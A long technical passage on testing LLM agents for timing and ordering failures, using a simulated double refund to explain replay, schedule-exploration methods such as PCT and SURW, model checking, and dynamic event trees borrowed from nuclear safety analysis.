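For a full replay, the tester would use stored results to the end. To branch, the tester would use them only up to a chosen point, then run the agent live from there as many times as necessary. If an episode has 40 model calls and the tester branches after call 30, 20 continuations take 200 new calls, while 20 complete episodes would take 800. But all 20 continuations share one history, so their failure rate applies only to episodes that reach that same point.

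When AgentRewind returns to an earlier step, it gives the agent a summary of what it learned from the abandoned attempt. Testers have to switch this summary off because it strongly affects how the agent performs. GPT-5.4 completed 87.8% of the tasks with it and 51.2% without it. If the summary mentions a double payment, for example, the tester can't see how the agent would have acted without that knowledge.

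Restoring only part of the state can also distort the results. In a variant that restored the agent's history but not its files, so that the two no longer matched, GPT-5.4 completed 43.9% of tasks, compared with 62.2% with no rewinding.

AgentRewind restores only the agent's working files. It can't reverse a network request, a call to an outside service or a change in a program running elsewhere. Restoring files covers most of what matters for a coding agent, but the refund agent's important effects are all in the shop's records. The simulated shop therefore needs its own snapshots, taken at the same moments as the file snapshots. These must include the orders, payments and approvals, the clock, the queue of future events and the state of every random generator. If a snapshot left out the queue, the approval would never expire in any branch.

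### When stored replies no longer apply

Replay is exact only if nothing changes, but a search for dangerous orderings has to move events. A stored reply is still valid if the model would have received exactly the same input in the new ordering.

In the simulated refund, the first agent read the order at 1.5 seconds, obtained approval at 3.5 and paid at 5.5, while the second agent credited the order at 4 seconds. If the tester moves the credit to 2.5 seconds, the ordering changes, but the first agent still reads an order without a refund and gets its approval. All its stored replies apply, so the tester can confirm the double payment without calling the model.

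Now suppose the tester moves the credit to 1 second. The order record now shows a refund when the agent reads it, but the agent's next stored reply, a request for approval, responded to a record that showed no refund. If the program returned that reply anyway, the replay would show a double payment that the real agent might never make. From this point on, the tester has to call the model again, and more than once because its replies vary.

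A program can find this point automatically. AgentRewind stores a hash of each input, a short code that changes if any part of the input changes. During a replay, the tester's program can hash each new input and switch to live calls at the first mismatch. Even a different timestamp causes a mismatch. Ignoring timestamps saves model calls, but assumes that the agent would have made the same decision at a different time.

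### Comparing two orderings with the same seeds

When the model has to run live, chance affects the results of both orderings being compared. The tester can reduce this noise by running both orderings with seed 1, then both with seed 2, and so on, and comparing the outcomes within each pair. Simulation specialists call this method common random numbers.

SGLang's seeded sampling uses the seed to generate a random number for each token, adds it to the token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. If two event orderings lead to similar scores and use the same random numbers, the model will usually pick the same token in both. An agent that happens to be careless under seed 7 will then tend to be careless in both orderings, so subtracting one result from the other cancels out much of that luck.

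The saving depends on *d*, the share of pairs in which the two outcomes differ. To detect a difference between failure rates *p₁* and *p₂* with the same error limits as in the screening test, the tester needs approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*d* − (*p₁* − *p₂*)²] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

pairs. Suppose X fails in 10% of runs and Y in 20%. With unrelated seeds, the outcomes would differ in 26% of pairs, and the formula gives the same 196 runs per ordering as before. If pairing lowers *d* to 14%, 102 pairs are enough. The minimum is 71, when every seed that fails under X also fails under Y.

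The pairing weakens once the two runs produce different text. If one reply is three tokens longer than the other, the random numbers that influenced a decision in one run may be used to choose unrelated words in the other. Giving each model call its own seed, based on the episode number and the step, limits this misalignment because the random numbers line up again at the start of each call. But if the agent takes an extra step in one ordering, the call for that step has no match in the other.

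Differences between server batches also weaken the pairing. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how token probabilities changed when four small models processed the same prompt alongside different requests. The changes were significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. If a token's probability is 50% in one batch and 51% in another, the same random number leads to a different choice in about 1% of cases. In a reply with 100 such choices, the chance that at least one changes is 63%. Paired seeds therefore work best with deterministic software, or with an agent whose token probabilities are mostly close to 0 or 1.

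When the pairing fails completely, the comparison is usually no worse than one with unrelated seeds, as long as the tester calculates *d* from the actual results. A pilot of about 50 pairs gives a rough estimate of how much the pairing helps.

The tester can also give both orderings the same random outages and delays in the simulated shop, which works even with a hosted model that ignores seeds. Each tool and each kind of event needs its own random number generator. If they share one, a single extra retry by the agent uses up a number and changes every later delay in that run.

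A tester can also pair runs without a seed by branching. The tester restores the same recorded episode twice, just before the point where the orderings differ, and continues it once in each order. The two runs are identical up to that point, so they can vary only after it. The tester has to repeat this from many recorded episodes, since a difference found in one may depend on something unusual in its history.

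## Searching through the possible orderings

In a simulated shop with repeatable runs, a tester can force the refund's events into any order, but has to choose which orders to run. Developers of parallel programs have worked on this problem for decades. The threads in their programs, which run at the same time, correspond to the refund's four actors: the agent, the customer, the second agent and the clock that ends the approval. In both cases, a program called a scheduler decides which thread or actor moves next, so the order isn't left to chance.

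### Running every ordering

Full enumeration treats a run as a series of choices about which actor moves next:

1. Run one ordering to the end and record every choice.
2. Go back to the last choice that has an untried alternative.
3. Restore the state at that point, take the alternative and continue to the end.
4. Repeat until no untried alternative remains.

For the refund, this produces all 210 orderings. Running each one separately would take 840 agent steps, four per ordering. But many orderings begin the same way, so branching from snapshots reduces the total to 364.

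Running each ordering once is not enough when the agent behaves randomly. If the agent makes its mistake in 20% of runs with a bad ordering, the tester needs 14 separate runs of that ordering for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. Running every ordering 14 times takes 2,940 episodes.

Enumeration also works poorly under a time limit. It changes the last choices in a run first, so the early runs differ only near the end. *Selectively Uniform Concurrency Testing* (Zhao, Wolff and colleagues, 2025) points out that a systematic search of a large program may use its whole budget on a small group of similar orderings.

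### Leaving out equivalent orderings

Some steps can trade places without changing anything. If the customer's withdrawal (E1) and the approval's expiry (E3) happen one right after the other and touch different fields, the records end up the same either way. Partial-order reduction groups orderings that differ only by such swaps and runs one from each group. Patrice Godefroid's VeriSoft, a tool from 1997, applied the idea to ordinary programs. A common version works as follows:

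1. Run one ordering and log what each step reads and writes.
2. Find pairs of steps by different actors that touch the same item, where at least one of them writes to it.
3. For each pair that could have occurred the other way round, go back to just before the earlier step and start a run that reverses the pair.
4. Do the same with every new run until no untested reversal remains.

Suppose that E1, E2 and E3 change separate fields and that each matters only relative to two of the agent's steps:

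| Event | Steps that matter | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| E1: withdrawal | A1 and A3 | The agent reads any withdrawal at A1, and a failure condition compares its time with the payment's |
| E2: credit | A1 and A3 | The agent reads any credit at A1, and the second agent's software looks for the payment |
| E3: expiry | A2 and A3 | The approval begins at A2, and a failure condition compares its expiry with the payment |

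Each event can come before both of its steps, between them or after both. That gives 3³ = 27 classes, nine of which contain the double payment. With 14 runs per class, the tester needs 378 episodes instead of 2,940.

The failure conditions have to count as readers of the records. The shop's payment software never reads the approval, so E3 and A3 would appear interchangeable in a log of reads and writes alone. A reduction based on that log could skip the orderings in which the agent pays on an expired approval.

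### Events that commute only in the database

The 27 classes apply to an agent that learns about events only by reading the records. Many agents also receive notifications, which stay in the model's context in the order they arrived.

Suppose the customer withdraws and the second agent credits the order, both between A1 and A2. The database looks the same whichever happens first, but the model's context differs. A withdrawal followed by a credit could look like a mistake that needs correcting, while a credit followed by a withdrawal could look like a customer who already has the money. ChronosAttack changed agents' decisions by reordering tool responses without changing their content, so the tester can't assume the model will treat the two versions alike.

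If the agent is notified of every event as it happens, only events after A4 can still be swapped safely. The number of classes rises from 27 to 193, so the reduction saves almost no work. Timestamps and change histories have a similar effect if the agent reads them.

A tester can fix this by treating the agent's context as another shared record that every notification writes to, then comparing hashes of the model's inputs, as in a replay. If two orderings produce the same inputs given the same earlier replies, and the failure conditions don't depend on which ordering occurred, only one needs to be tested. This holds even for a model that answers randomly, because identical inputs produce the same distribution of answers.

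The agent's program could also sort waiting notifications before each model call. Then only the gap in which each event falls would matter, leaving 5³ = 125 classes. The tester should use this shortcut only if the deployed agent sorts its notifications too.

### Limiting forced switches

A forced switch occurs when the scheduler interrupts an actor that could have continued. In 2007, Musuvathi and Qadeer proposed trying the orderings with the fewest forced switches first, and the testing tool CHESS works this way. As Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues (2010), in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, describe it, CHESS lets threads run without interruption except at a few chosen steps. The search proceeds in stages:

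1. Run every ordering with no forced switches, so that each actor finishes before the next one starts.
2. Run every ordering with one forced switch, trying each possible place for it.
3. Raise the limit by one and continue until the budget runs out.

For the refund, the stages contain the following orderings:

| Forced switches | Orderings | Orderings with a double payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0 |
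| 1 | 108 | 40 |
| 2 | 72 | 40 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 |

The search finds the double payment at the second stage. The saving is small here but grows with the length of the episode. For example, with 20 agent steps and five external events, only 34,920 of the 6,375,600 orderings need at most one forced switch.

If the agent is waiting for a supervisor, it can't continue, so moving to another actor isn't a forced switch and doesn't count towards the limit. This rule suits agents well because outside events are most likely to arrive during long waits.

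Delay bounding, a related method by Emmi, Qadeer and Rakamarić, starts from a fixed rule for which actor moves next. The scheduler may depart from the rule only a limited number of times, each time by making the next actor in line wait. With either method, a completed stage covers every ordering within its limit, though an agent whose behavior is random may still have behaved well by luck.

### Random priorities

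Burckhardt and colleagues developed probabilistic concurrency testing (PCT) for programs that are too large to enumerate. It makes very few random choices per run. The tester supplies the number of actors *n*, the maximum number of steps *k* and a depth *d*, which is the number of ordering constraints the failure needs. The double payment has a depth of two, because the credit must come after A1 and before A3. Each run works as follows:

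1. Give the *n* actors random priorities, keeping *d* − 1 lower priorities in reserve.
2. Pick *d* − 1 random step numbers between 1 and *k* as change points.
3. At every step, let the actor with the highest priority move, unless it is waiting for something.
4. When the run reaches a change point, give the actor that has just moved one of the reserved low priorities.

If some set of *d* constraints is enough to cause the failure, each run finds it with a probability of at least

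1 / (*n* × *k*^(*d*−1))

The actor that has to wait under the first constraint gets the lowest starting priority with probability 1/*n*. Each remaining constraint needs a change point at one particular step, which has probability 1/*k*. These choices are independent, so the probabilities multiply.

For three actors and 40 steps, the guarantee leads to these numbers of runs:

| Constraints | Minimum chance per run | Runs for a 95% chance | Runs if the agent errs in 20% of bad orderings |
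|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3 | 8 | 44 |
| 2 | 1 in 120 | 358 | about 1,800 |
| 3 | 1 in 4,800 | about 14,400 | about 71,900 |

The last column assumes a new random ordering for every run. If the tester instead drew 180 orderings and ran each ten times, the same 1,800 runs would have only a 74% chance of finding the two-constraint failure. Repeating runs helps the tester compare known orderings but wastes effort while they are still looking for one that fails.

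The guarantee is a worst-case bound. For the refund, with four actors and seven steps, the bound is 1 in 28, but the actual chance of a double payment is 1 in 7 because the change point can fall after either A1 or A2, and the agent only needs a higher priority than the second agent.

Burckhardt and colleagues found similar gaps when they ran each of six programs a million times. For Dryad, a system for distributed computing, PCT guaranteed a 1 in 50,000 chance of finding the bug in each run, but it found the bug in 16.4% of runs. Neither running the program under heavy load nor inserting random pauses found it in a million runs.

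The comparison with CHESS is less convincing. CHESS found the Dryad bug after about 1,000 runs and a bug in a work queue after about 200, while PCT found them after 35 and 6. But PCT's measured success rate on the work queue was only 0.2%, which means 500 runs on average, so finding the bug on the sixth run was probably luck.

### Where an agent breaks the PCT guarantee

The proof makes assumptions that suit a conventional program better than a language-model agent:

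- A known maximum number of steps. An agent may take 15 steps in one run and 60 in the next. If the tester sets *k* to 40, no change point can fall in the last 20 steps of the longer run, and the guarantee no longer holds.
- A known number of actors. An agent that starts helper agents adds actors during the run.
- A next step that stays the same while others move. A paused thread that is about to write to a record will still write to it when it resumes. An agent that has not yet called its model may do something else after a new notification.
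- The same result from the same ordering. The proof treats a failure as a fixed set of orderings, but an agent may fail in only some runs of a bad ordering.

The remedy for the first two is to have the agent's program cap the number of steps and helpers, and to use those caps as *k* and *n*. This can require many more runs, since raising *k* from 40 to 120 triples the number for a two-constraint failure and multiplies it by nine for a three-constraint failure. Burckhardt and colleagues' tool instead used the step count from the previous run. They accepted that this could weaken the guarantee a little, but the loss could be much larger for an agent whose step count varies fourfold between runs.

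Treating the model call and the effect of the tool call as separate steps helps with the third, because other events can no longer change the request once the model has replied.

The fourth changes the formula. If the agent errs in at least a fraction *q* of runs under every ordering that meets the constraints, the guarantee becomes *q* / (*n* × *k*^(*d*−1)). The tester rarely knows *q*. If 1,800 runs produce no failure, that is good evidence against a two-constraint failure with a *q* of 20%, but little evidence against one with a *q* of 1%.

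Polling can also stall a run, because a strict scheduler never runs the supervisor while a higher-priority agent keeps checking whether its approval has arrived. Burckhardt and colleagues' tool detects threads that make no progress and occasionally lowers their priority. This slightly disturbs the random choices, and PCT's success rate on one program was 49.2%, just below the guaranteed 50%.

### How many constraints failures need

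PCT is practical only if most failures need few constraints. Burckhardt and colleagues expected this to be true, partly because of a 2008 study of real concurrency bugs by Lu and colleagues, and their own results agree. Of the bugs they list in eight programs, five needed one constraint and three needed two. The five include previously unknown bugs in Firefox and Internet Explorer. But PCT is designed for bugs that need few constraints and will mostly find those, so this sample probably understates how common the others are.

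Some bugs depend on more ordering constraints. Triggering one found in Firefox's JavaScript engine in 2026 took a plan with three ordering constraints and a condition on the value of a variable. An earlier plan with a single constraint produced the intended order in every run but never caused the crash. RaceBench, a collection of programs with artificial bugs, includes bugs that need up to 12 constraints. Zhao and colleagues found that PCT did worse on RaceBench than choosing a random thread at each step.

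The evidence for agents is much thinner. Counting the constraints in cases described earlier gives small numbers:

| Case | Ordering constraints |
|---|---|
| Live traffic reaches a database before it exists (LangGraph) | 1 |
| Double refund | 2 |
| One agent copies a faulty service while another repairs the originals (Kubernetes) | 2 |
| DynamoDB outage, with conventional programs | At least 3 |

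In the Kubernetes case, agent A had to list the services before B created its copy, and B had to read the version before A repaired it. Khan's formal model also produced each of its four kinds of conflict with only two agents and at most four operations, although Khan chose those limits in advance.

These cases can't show how deep agent failures usually are, because people notice and explain simple failures more easily than complicated ones. Ordering constraints may also be the wrong measure for some agent failures. For example, an agent might pay twice only if the credit arrives between A1 and A3 and the customer's message sounds urgent. No set of ordering constraints can describe how urgent a message sounds.

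### Sampling orderings evenly

Choosing a random actor at every step produces a very uneven mix of orderings. The agent has four steps to take and the second agent has only one, yet each is equally likely to move next. The credit therefore comes before A1 in half of all runs and after A4 in only 1 in 16. If the agent took 20 steps, the credit would come after the last one in about one run in a million.

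Zhao and colleagues correct this by weighting each actor by the number of steps it has left. At the start of the refund, the agent has four of the seven remaining steps, so it moves first with probability 4/7. This matches the proportion of orderings that begin with A1, which is 120 of 210. Updating the weights after every step makes all the orderings equally likely.

Sampling can still miss important cases in a long episode. Suppose two agents take 20 steps each, and a failure occurs only if the second agent takes all 20 of its steps between the first agent's tenth and eleventh. That ordering could easily happen if the first agent is waiting for a supervisor, but it is only one of about 138 billion possible orderings.

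The full method, selectively uniform random walk (SURW), therefore samples evenly only over events that the tester selects, such as those that touch payment records:

1. Mark the events of interest and use a trial run to count how many each actor performs.
2. Choose which actor will perform the next marked event, weighting each actor by the number it has left.
3. Let the actors carry on with unmarked steps in random order, but hold back any other actor that reaches a marked event.
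4. Once the chosen actor has performed its marked event, reduce its count by one and choose again.

The next table compares the chance per run of finding each failure, with PCT set to a depth of two:

| Method | Double refund | Whole job between two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random actor at each step | 37.5% | 1 in 1.1 billion |
| All orderings equally likely | 40% | 1 in 138 billion |
| PCT | 14% | 1 in 80 |
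| SURW with only the decisive events marked | 33% | 1 in 6 |

SURW's last figure depends on the tester marking exactly these four events: the first agent's tenth and eleventh steps, and the second agent's first and last. PCT doesn't require the tester to know which events matter. For a short episode like the refund, sampling the orderings evenly is simpler and works better than either method.

Zhao and colleagues deliberately gave SURW a poor choice of events, which was every access to one randomly selected variable. SURW still found 35 of 39 bugs in two collections of test programs, while PCT found 33 and choosing a random thread at each step found 21. On RaceBench, SURW found 944 of 1,500 bugs. Partial-order sampling (POS), which combines random choice with ideas from partial-order reduction, found 885, and PCT found at most 461.

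These methods need an accurate count of the remaining events. An agent that retries or changes its plan makes the count wrong, and the sampling is then only roughly even. Trying several methods is therefore sensible and need not take much work. *Fray* (2025), a testing tool for Java programs, offers PCT, POS and SURW as alternative settings, and one of its developers added SURW in a day with about 200 lines of code.

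### Using a language model to choose orderings

The Firefox bug with three constraints came from REINS, a system that uses a language model to decide which orderings are worth trying. Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang (2026), in *REINS*, tested it on ordinary parallel programs with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It works in a loop:

1. The program runs normally while REINS records which threads read and write each shared variable.
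2. The model reads the relevant code and proposes possible bugs.
3. For each candidate it selects, a second model session writes a schedule plan, which lists the events that must happen in order and any values that variables must have at the time.
4. A scheduler holds threads back to follow the plan and chooses randomly wherever the plan doesn't apply.
5. If the planned order doesn't occur, or occurs without a failure, the session revises the plan or looks for evidence that the bug doesn't exist.

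Each candidate gets up to five versions of its plan and 50 runs per version. For the double refund, the plan would be A1, then E2, then A3, with the condition that the order shows no refund at A1. The scheduler would delay the second agent until A1 and the payment until the credit.

On 52 programs with one known bug each, REINS found 48 of the bugs, compared with 47 for the best conventional method and 44 for the better of two PCT settings. It needed no more than about 100 controlled runs for any of them, while the other methods sometimes needed thousands. But the model's reasoning made it 100 to 1,000 times slower, and it took a median of about seven minutes per bug.

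On RaceBench, REINS found 769 of 1,500 bugs in five hours per program, and SURW found 731. But each method did better on seven of the 15 base programs, and they tied on the other. Zhang and colleagues also ran each method only once, so another run could reverse the result. The six previously unknown bugs that REINS found in two Mozilla projects are more persuasive evidence for it. Developers confirmed and fixed three of them.

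The trade-off may be more favourable when the program under test is itself a language-model agent. Thousands of random controlled runs of an ordinary program can take less compute than one long piece of reasoning, but each run of an agent already requires many model calls, so a method that needs few runs is more attractive. Zhang and colleagues did not test this. REINS currently works only on C and C++ programs and detects only crashes, failed internal checks and programs that hang. To detect a double payment, an adapted version would have to check the shop's records.

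REINS also misses whatever its model doesn't propose. In one group of programs, choosing threads at random found 30 bugs, and REINS found the same 30 plus another 38. Zhang and colleagues suggest running the random search first, because it takes little compute, and then using the model to find the harder bugs.

*Directed Neuro-Symbolic Stochastic Execution* (Koorma, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a method for distributed AI programs, uses a language model to rank the possible next moves. The model can't remove any moves, so a poor ranking wastes time but doesn't permanently exclude the ordering that fails. If the ranking is incomplete or badly formed, the program uses a random order instead.

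### Model checking a simplified version

A model checker explores every state that a formal description of a system can reach. It starts from the initial state, applies each possible next step, and continues from every new state. If it reaches a state that breaks a rule, it reports the steps that led there. If it finishes without finding one, the description obeys the rule within the limits the tester set.

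Model checkers save work by merging paths that lead to the same state. The refund's 210 orderings pass through only 40 combinations of completed events, but a state must also include what the agent has read. A language model's context contains the whole history, so two paths that produce the same database records often can't be merged. The formal description therefore has to replace the language model with something simpler.

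The checker can assume, as Khan's model does, that the agent always does the same thing after reading the same records. It can then find conflicts like the double refund, but it doesn't cover the 2% of episodes in which an agent pays despite seeing a credit.

The opposite option is to let the agent make any permitted tool call at any moment. The checker then explores every possible mistake, including ones the real agent would never make. This helps test the software around the agent. Suppose the payment service refuses a second refund for the same request, and the second agent's credits go through the same service. If the checker finds no path to two refunds, no agent can cause a double refund in the described system.

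The proof does not cover differences between the description and the real shop. For instance, the two agents might use different request numbers for the same refund, or a restart might erase the list of past payments.

The results of a search also depend on its limits. In *CONCUR*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) used the model checker Java PathFinder to test parallel programs written by language models. To keep the number of states manageable, they fixed small numbers of threads and loop repetitions, and stopped following any path that grew to ten times the longest path in a reference solution. In a manual check, the error reports had a precision of 92%. A program that passed had no detected errors within those limits, but might still fail with more threads.

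Letting the agent take any action also makes some rules impossible to prove. If the payment service doesn't check for withdrawals, an unrestricted agent can always pay after the customer has withdrawn, and the checker will report a failure immediately. The tester has to run the real agent to measure how often it would ignore a withdrawal it has seen, because that depends on the language model.

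## Sampling event times with Monte Carlo and dynamic event trees

The search methods above explore possible orderings of events, but most ignore how long events take and how likely they are. To estimate how often a failure occurs, or to find failures that depend on a timeout, the tester has to simulate event times and give each outcome a probability. Nuclear engineers have developed software for this since the mid-1980s. Their main tool is the dynamic event tree, in which a running simulation determines when the tree branches.

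### What a fixed event tree leaves to the analyst

A fixed event tree requires the analyst to set the order of events in advance. *Dynamic generation of accident progression event trees* (Hakobyan, Aldemir and colleagues, 2008) shows why this can be difficult. During a severe reactor accident, hydrogen can collect in the containment, the building around the reactor, and burn. A burn just as the molten core breaks through the reactor vessel could rupture the containment, but an earlier burn may already have used up much of the hydrogen and oxygen. The fixed tree therefore has to include possible burns at several stages, and the analyst estimates each peak pressure partly by judgement.

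If event A can come before or after event B, the analyst runs extra calculations to settle the order or assumes one. Hakobyan and colleagues say that a fixed tree for a single starting event may need hundreds of manually prepared simulations and take a year or more. *MCDET*, in which the German reactor safety organisation GRS describes one of the newer methods, adds that the results of conventional analysis depend strongly on which experts build the model.

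A fixed tree for the refund might branch on whether the order already shows a refund, whether the approval is valid and whether the payment succeeds. Even if the analyst assigns the right probability to each branch, the tree has no path in which the second agent credits the order after the first branch point. Including all three external events at each of the five points where they can occur would take 15 more branch points.

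### How a dynamic event tree grows

In a dynamic event tree, the program adds a question only when the simulation reaches a situation that raises it:

1. Start the simulator from the initial state, with a probability of 1.
2. Run it until it meets a branching condition, such as a payment request reaching the payment service.
3. Save the complete state.
4. Start one run from that state for each possible outcome.
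5. Multiply the probability of the run so far by the probability of the outcome, given everything that has already happened.
6. Drop any run whose probability falls below a chosen cut-off, and add that probability to a running total of what the tree has left out.
7. Continue until every remaining run ends, then add up the probabilities of those that meet the failure condition.

Suppose 1% of payment responses get lost after the payment has taken effect. The agent then sees a timeout and sends the payment again in 60% of cases. The payment software blocks nine in ten repeated requests. The tree grows as follows:

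| Branching condition | Outcome | Chance of the outcome | Probability of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payment takes effect | The response arrives | 99% | 0.99 |
| | The response gets lost | 1% | 0.01 |
| The agent sees a timeout | It checks the payment record | 40% | 0.004 |
| | It sends the payment again | 60% | 0.006 |
| A repeated request arrives | The software blocks it | 90% | 0.0054 |
| | The software pays again | 10% | 0.0006 |

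The double payment has a probability of 6 in 10,000. With a cut-off of 1 in 1,000, the program would have dropped that run and reported no double payments.

The question about repeated requests comes up only in the run that contains a repeated request. Sandia National Laboratories considers this a general advantage of dynamic event trees.

### Which pipe breaks first

Hakobyan and colleagues built ADAPT (Analysis of Dynamic Accident Progression Trees) at Ohio State University and Sandia National Laboratories. The program starts, stops and restarts an existing reactor simulator. The simulator has to read its input from text, save its state, accept stopping conditions from the user and show in its output which condition stopped it. Many computers can run different branches at once. According to Sandia's *ADAPT*, the software can handle trees of over a million branches.

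The 2008 paper used MELCOR, a simulator of severe reactor accidents, to study a power station that has lost all electricity and its backup supply of cooling water. Heat and pressure slowly weaken the main pipe leaving the reactor, a smaller pipe called the surge line, and the thin tubes in the steam generators. If one of the pipes breaks first, the pressure falls, which prevents a large early release through the tubes, but if the tubes break first, radioactive material can bypass the containment and escape.

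MELCOR calculates a damage measure, *R*, for each part and normally treats the part as broken when *R* reaches 1. In the example that Hakobyan and colleagues plot, the surge line reaches 1 first, so a single run always produces the less dangerous order. But real parts fail at different values of *R*, so the researchers replaced the fixed threshold with a range of values based on the scatter in test data. ADAPT stops the simulation when any part's *R* reaches 0.518, 0.764, 1.00, 1.31 or 1.93, where the cumulative chance of a break is 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95%. It then starts one run in which the part breaks and one in which it holds.

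The probability at each stop assumes that the part survived the earlier ones. At the second stop, the chance of a break is (0.25 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05), or 21%. The same rule applies to a customer's withdrawal that has a 5% chance of arriving within one minute and a 25% chance within five. If it hasn't arrived after one minute, its chance of arriving in the next four minutes is 21%.

The tubes are closer to failure than either pipe until *R* reaches about 0.6, so they are the first to reach the stop at 0.518. There the tree gains a branch, with a probability of 5%, in which the tubes break first. The single run with a fixed threshold could not show this order. The branch's probability depends on where the stops are, and Hakobyan and colleagues chose theirs only as an illustration.

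ADAPT also keeps the simulations separate from the probabilities. If the analyst changes the spread of *R*, the program recalculates the tree in seconds, whereas simulating a single branch can take tens of hours. Similarly, if new logs changed the estimate of how often responses get lost, a tester could recalculate the tree without calling the language model again.

### Sampling times and branching on outcomes

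Fixed stops work less well when a failure depends on an event falling within a short window. In the earlier case where one customer message triggers both agents, the credit arrives at a random moment in the minute after A1. There is a 1 in 15 chance that it arrives in the first 4 seconds and causes a double payment.

A tree could divide the minute into six ten-second intervals, with one test in the middle of each. The first test would be at 5 seconds, after the payment, so the estimated probability would be zero. Testing just after the start of each interval would instead give 1 in 6. Sixty one-second intervals, each tested in the middle, would give the right answer but multiply the size of the tree by 60 for this event alone.

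MCDET, which stands for Monte Carlo Dynamic Event Tree, avoids the intervals. Kloos and Peschke (2006), in *MCDET*, describe how it draws continuous quantities, such as times, at random and then builds a separate tree of discrete outcomes for each set of draws. For the refund, it would work like this:

1. Draw the moment of the credit and the duration of each model call.
2. Run the episode and branch wherever a discrete outcome is uncertain.
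3. Add up the probabilities of the failing branches in that tree.
4. Repeat with new draws, and average the results over all the trees.

This method can save many runs. Suppose the payment software also blocks nine in ten duplicates in this case and the agent behaves consistently, so the true probability of a double payment is 1/15 × 1/10, or 1 in 150. In 300 ordinary Monte Carlo runs, the tester would see two double payments on average, and the estimate would have a standard error of about 70% of the true value. With MCDET's method, about 20 of the 300 random moments fall in the gap. Each of those runs splits in two when the duplicate request arrives, and the failing half counts as one tenth of a failure. The splits bring the total to about 320 runs, and the standard error falls to about 22% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need about 3,200 runs to match that.

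The saving comes entirely from the discrete outcome. If the second agent acts at a random moment of the day, as in the original example, there is a 98.6% chance that all 300 draws miss the gap, unless the tester biases the sampling towards it.

Kloos and Peschke used MCDET with MELCOR to study a loss of all power at a German nuclear plant. GRS has since added a module that simulates the crew, whose actions depend on the state of the plant and also change it. This module is the part of these nuclear tools most similar to an AI agent. However, it follows action sequences that analysts expect from the crew, while a language model may take actions that nobody has written down.

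### Comparisons with direct sampling

Karanki, Dang and colleagues (2018), in *A comparison of dynamic event tree methods*, tested two kinds of dynamic event tree on a chemical batch reactor, a system sensitive to both its starting conditions and how an accident unfolds. One kind divides continuous quantities into fixed values, and the other samples them. They compared both with a reference result from a large Monte Carlo simulation that used no tree.

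Karanki and colleagues report that the tree methods "fairly match" the reference with significantly less computation, but that accuracy depends on the method and the problem. A tree's estimate can differ from that of direct sampling. In the refund example, the tree with ten-second intervals gave an estimate that was either zero or two and a half times too high. A tester can check for this error by doubling the number of intervals and seeing whether the estimate changes.

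An earlier study suggests that a fixed tree can sometimes do just as well. *Conventional and dynamic safety analysis* (Podofillini and Dang, 2012) compared conventional methods with direct Monte Carlo simulation, also on a batch reactor. The two approaches gave consistent results for the overall risk and its main causes, provided that the analysts had defined the success criteria properly. These criteria state what has to happen, and by when, for the system to stay safe.

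Defining them took about 1,000 simulation runs, even for a small system. With fewer runs, the analysts could have gotten different results and missed important variants of the accidents. The fixed tree was adequate only because simulation had already supplied the timing. Similarly, a fixed tree for the refund works if it branches on whether the second agent credits the order within four seconds of A1, but the tester needs a simulation or a log to learn that the gap lasts four seconds.

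### What dynamic trees changed in nuclear studies

The Paul Scherrer Institute's *Dynamic methods in PSA* (probabilistic safety assessment, 2016) reports a larger effect in a study of Zion, a decommissioned nuclear plant in the United States. The researchers simulated pipe breaks between 2 and 8 inches wide. A larger break loses coolant faster but also lowers the pressure sooner, so the low-pressure pumps can start refilling the system earlier. After a smaller break, the pressure stays too high for those pumps until something else lowers it.

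A conventional analysis simplifies this by choosing one limiting scenario to stand for many. Here, choosing a 6-inch break instead of a 7-inch one changed the estimated frequency of core damage by a factor of ten. In a later comparison that divided the breaks into several size groups, the conventional model gave a core damage frequency of 3 in a million per year, while the dynamic tree gave 0.6 in a million.

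The conventional model also rated the larger breaks as the most dangerous, followed by the smallest, while in the dynamic tree a break of any size was about equally likely to lead to core damage. An engineer who relied on the conventional ranking might have spent money on the wrong breaks. The researchers had used dynamic simulations to develop the conventional model too, so the fivefold difference came from its simplified, pessimistic scenarios rather than from a lack of simulation data.

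The evidence from a flooding study is harder to interpret. *Dynamic and Classic PSA Plant Model Comparison for a Plant Internal Flooding* (Berchtold and Eraerds, 2023) models a leak of about 500 cubic metres of water an hour inside a reactor building. Two conventional programs produced nearly identical probabilities of flooding, as expected, because both used the same tree. MCDET gave a lower preliminary probability.

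In the conventional tree, the crew fails to diagnose the leak with a probability of 1.7 in 1,000, and the building then floods. This one path accounts for about 99.6% of the conventional result. In the dynamic model, if the diagnosis fails, two operators go to look for the leak and always find it. An analyst could add that second chance to a fixed tree, so the improvement is not all due to simulating time.

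The dynamic model checks whether the crew stops the water soon enough, which the conventional tree leaves out. In the study, water from the fastest leak takes 147 minutes to reach the pumps that remove the reactor's leftover heat. A slow alarm, a slow diagnosis and a first valve that won't close could delay the crew for up to 149 minutes. The conventional tree counts this case as a success because the crew eventually closes the valves.

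In both studies the dynamic model lowered the estimated risk, but agent testers shouldn't expect the same. Nuclear analysts deliberately make pessimistic assumptions when they simplify. A fixed tree for the refund is optimistic if it leaves out the second agent, so adding the real timing would raise the estimated risk.

### Branching on an agent's actions

These studies simulate physical plants and their crews, so using the method on a language-model agent is an extrapolation. The tester has to decide what triggers a branch and how to group the model's replies into a manageable number of outcomes.

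Three situations in the simulated shop can trigger a branch:

- A tool call can end in more than one way, for example with a response, an error or a lost response.
- An external event could occur before the agent's next step, and the result would depend on whether it does.
- The model is about to choose an action that affects a failure condition.

Any snapshot for branching holds the agent's context, the tools' records, the clock and the pending events. Here, the saved state must also include the probability of the run so far and, for each event that hasn't happened yet, how long the run has gone without it. If the program loses these waiting times, it will give the withdrawal in the earlier example the wrong probability after the first minute.

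A valve has two or three possible states, but a language model can write an almost unlimited number of different replies. The tester can group them by what they do:

1. Restore the same state 50 times and ask the model for a new reply each time.
2. Sort the replies by the tool they call and by the details that matter, such as the amount and the recipient of a payment. Ignore the wording.
3. Use each group's share of the 50 replies as the probability of that branch.
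4. Pick several replies at random from each group and continue from each one, dividing the group's probability equally among them.

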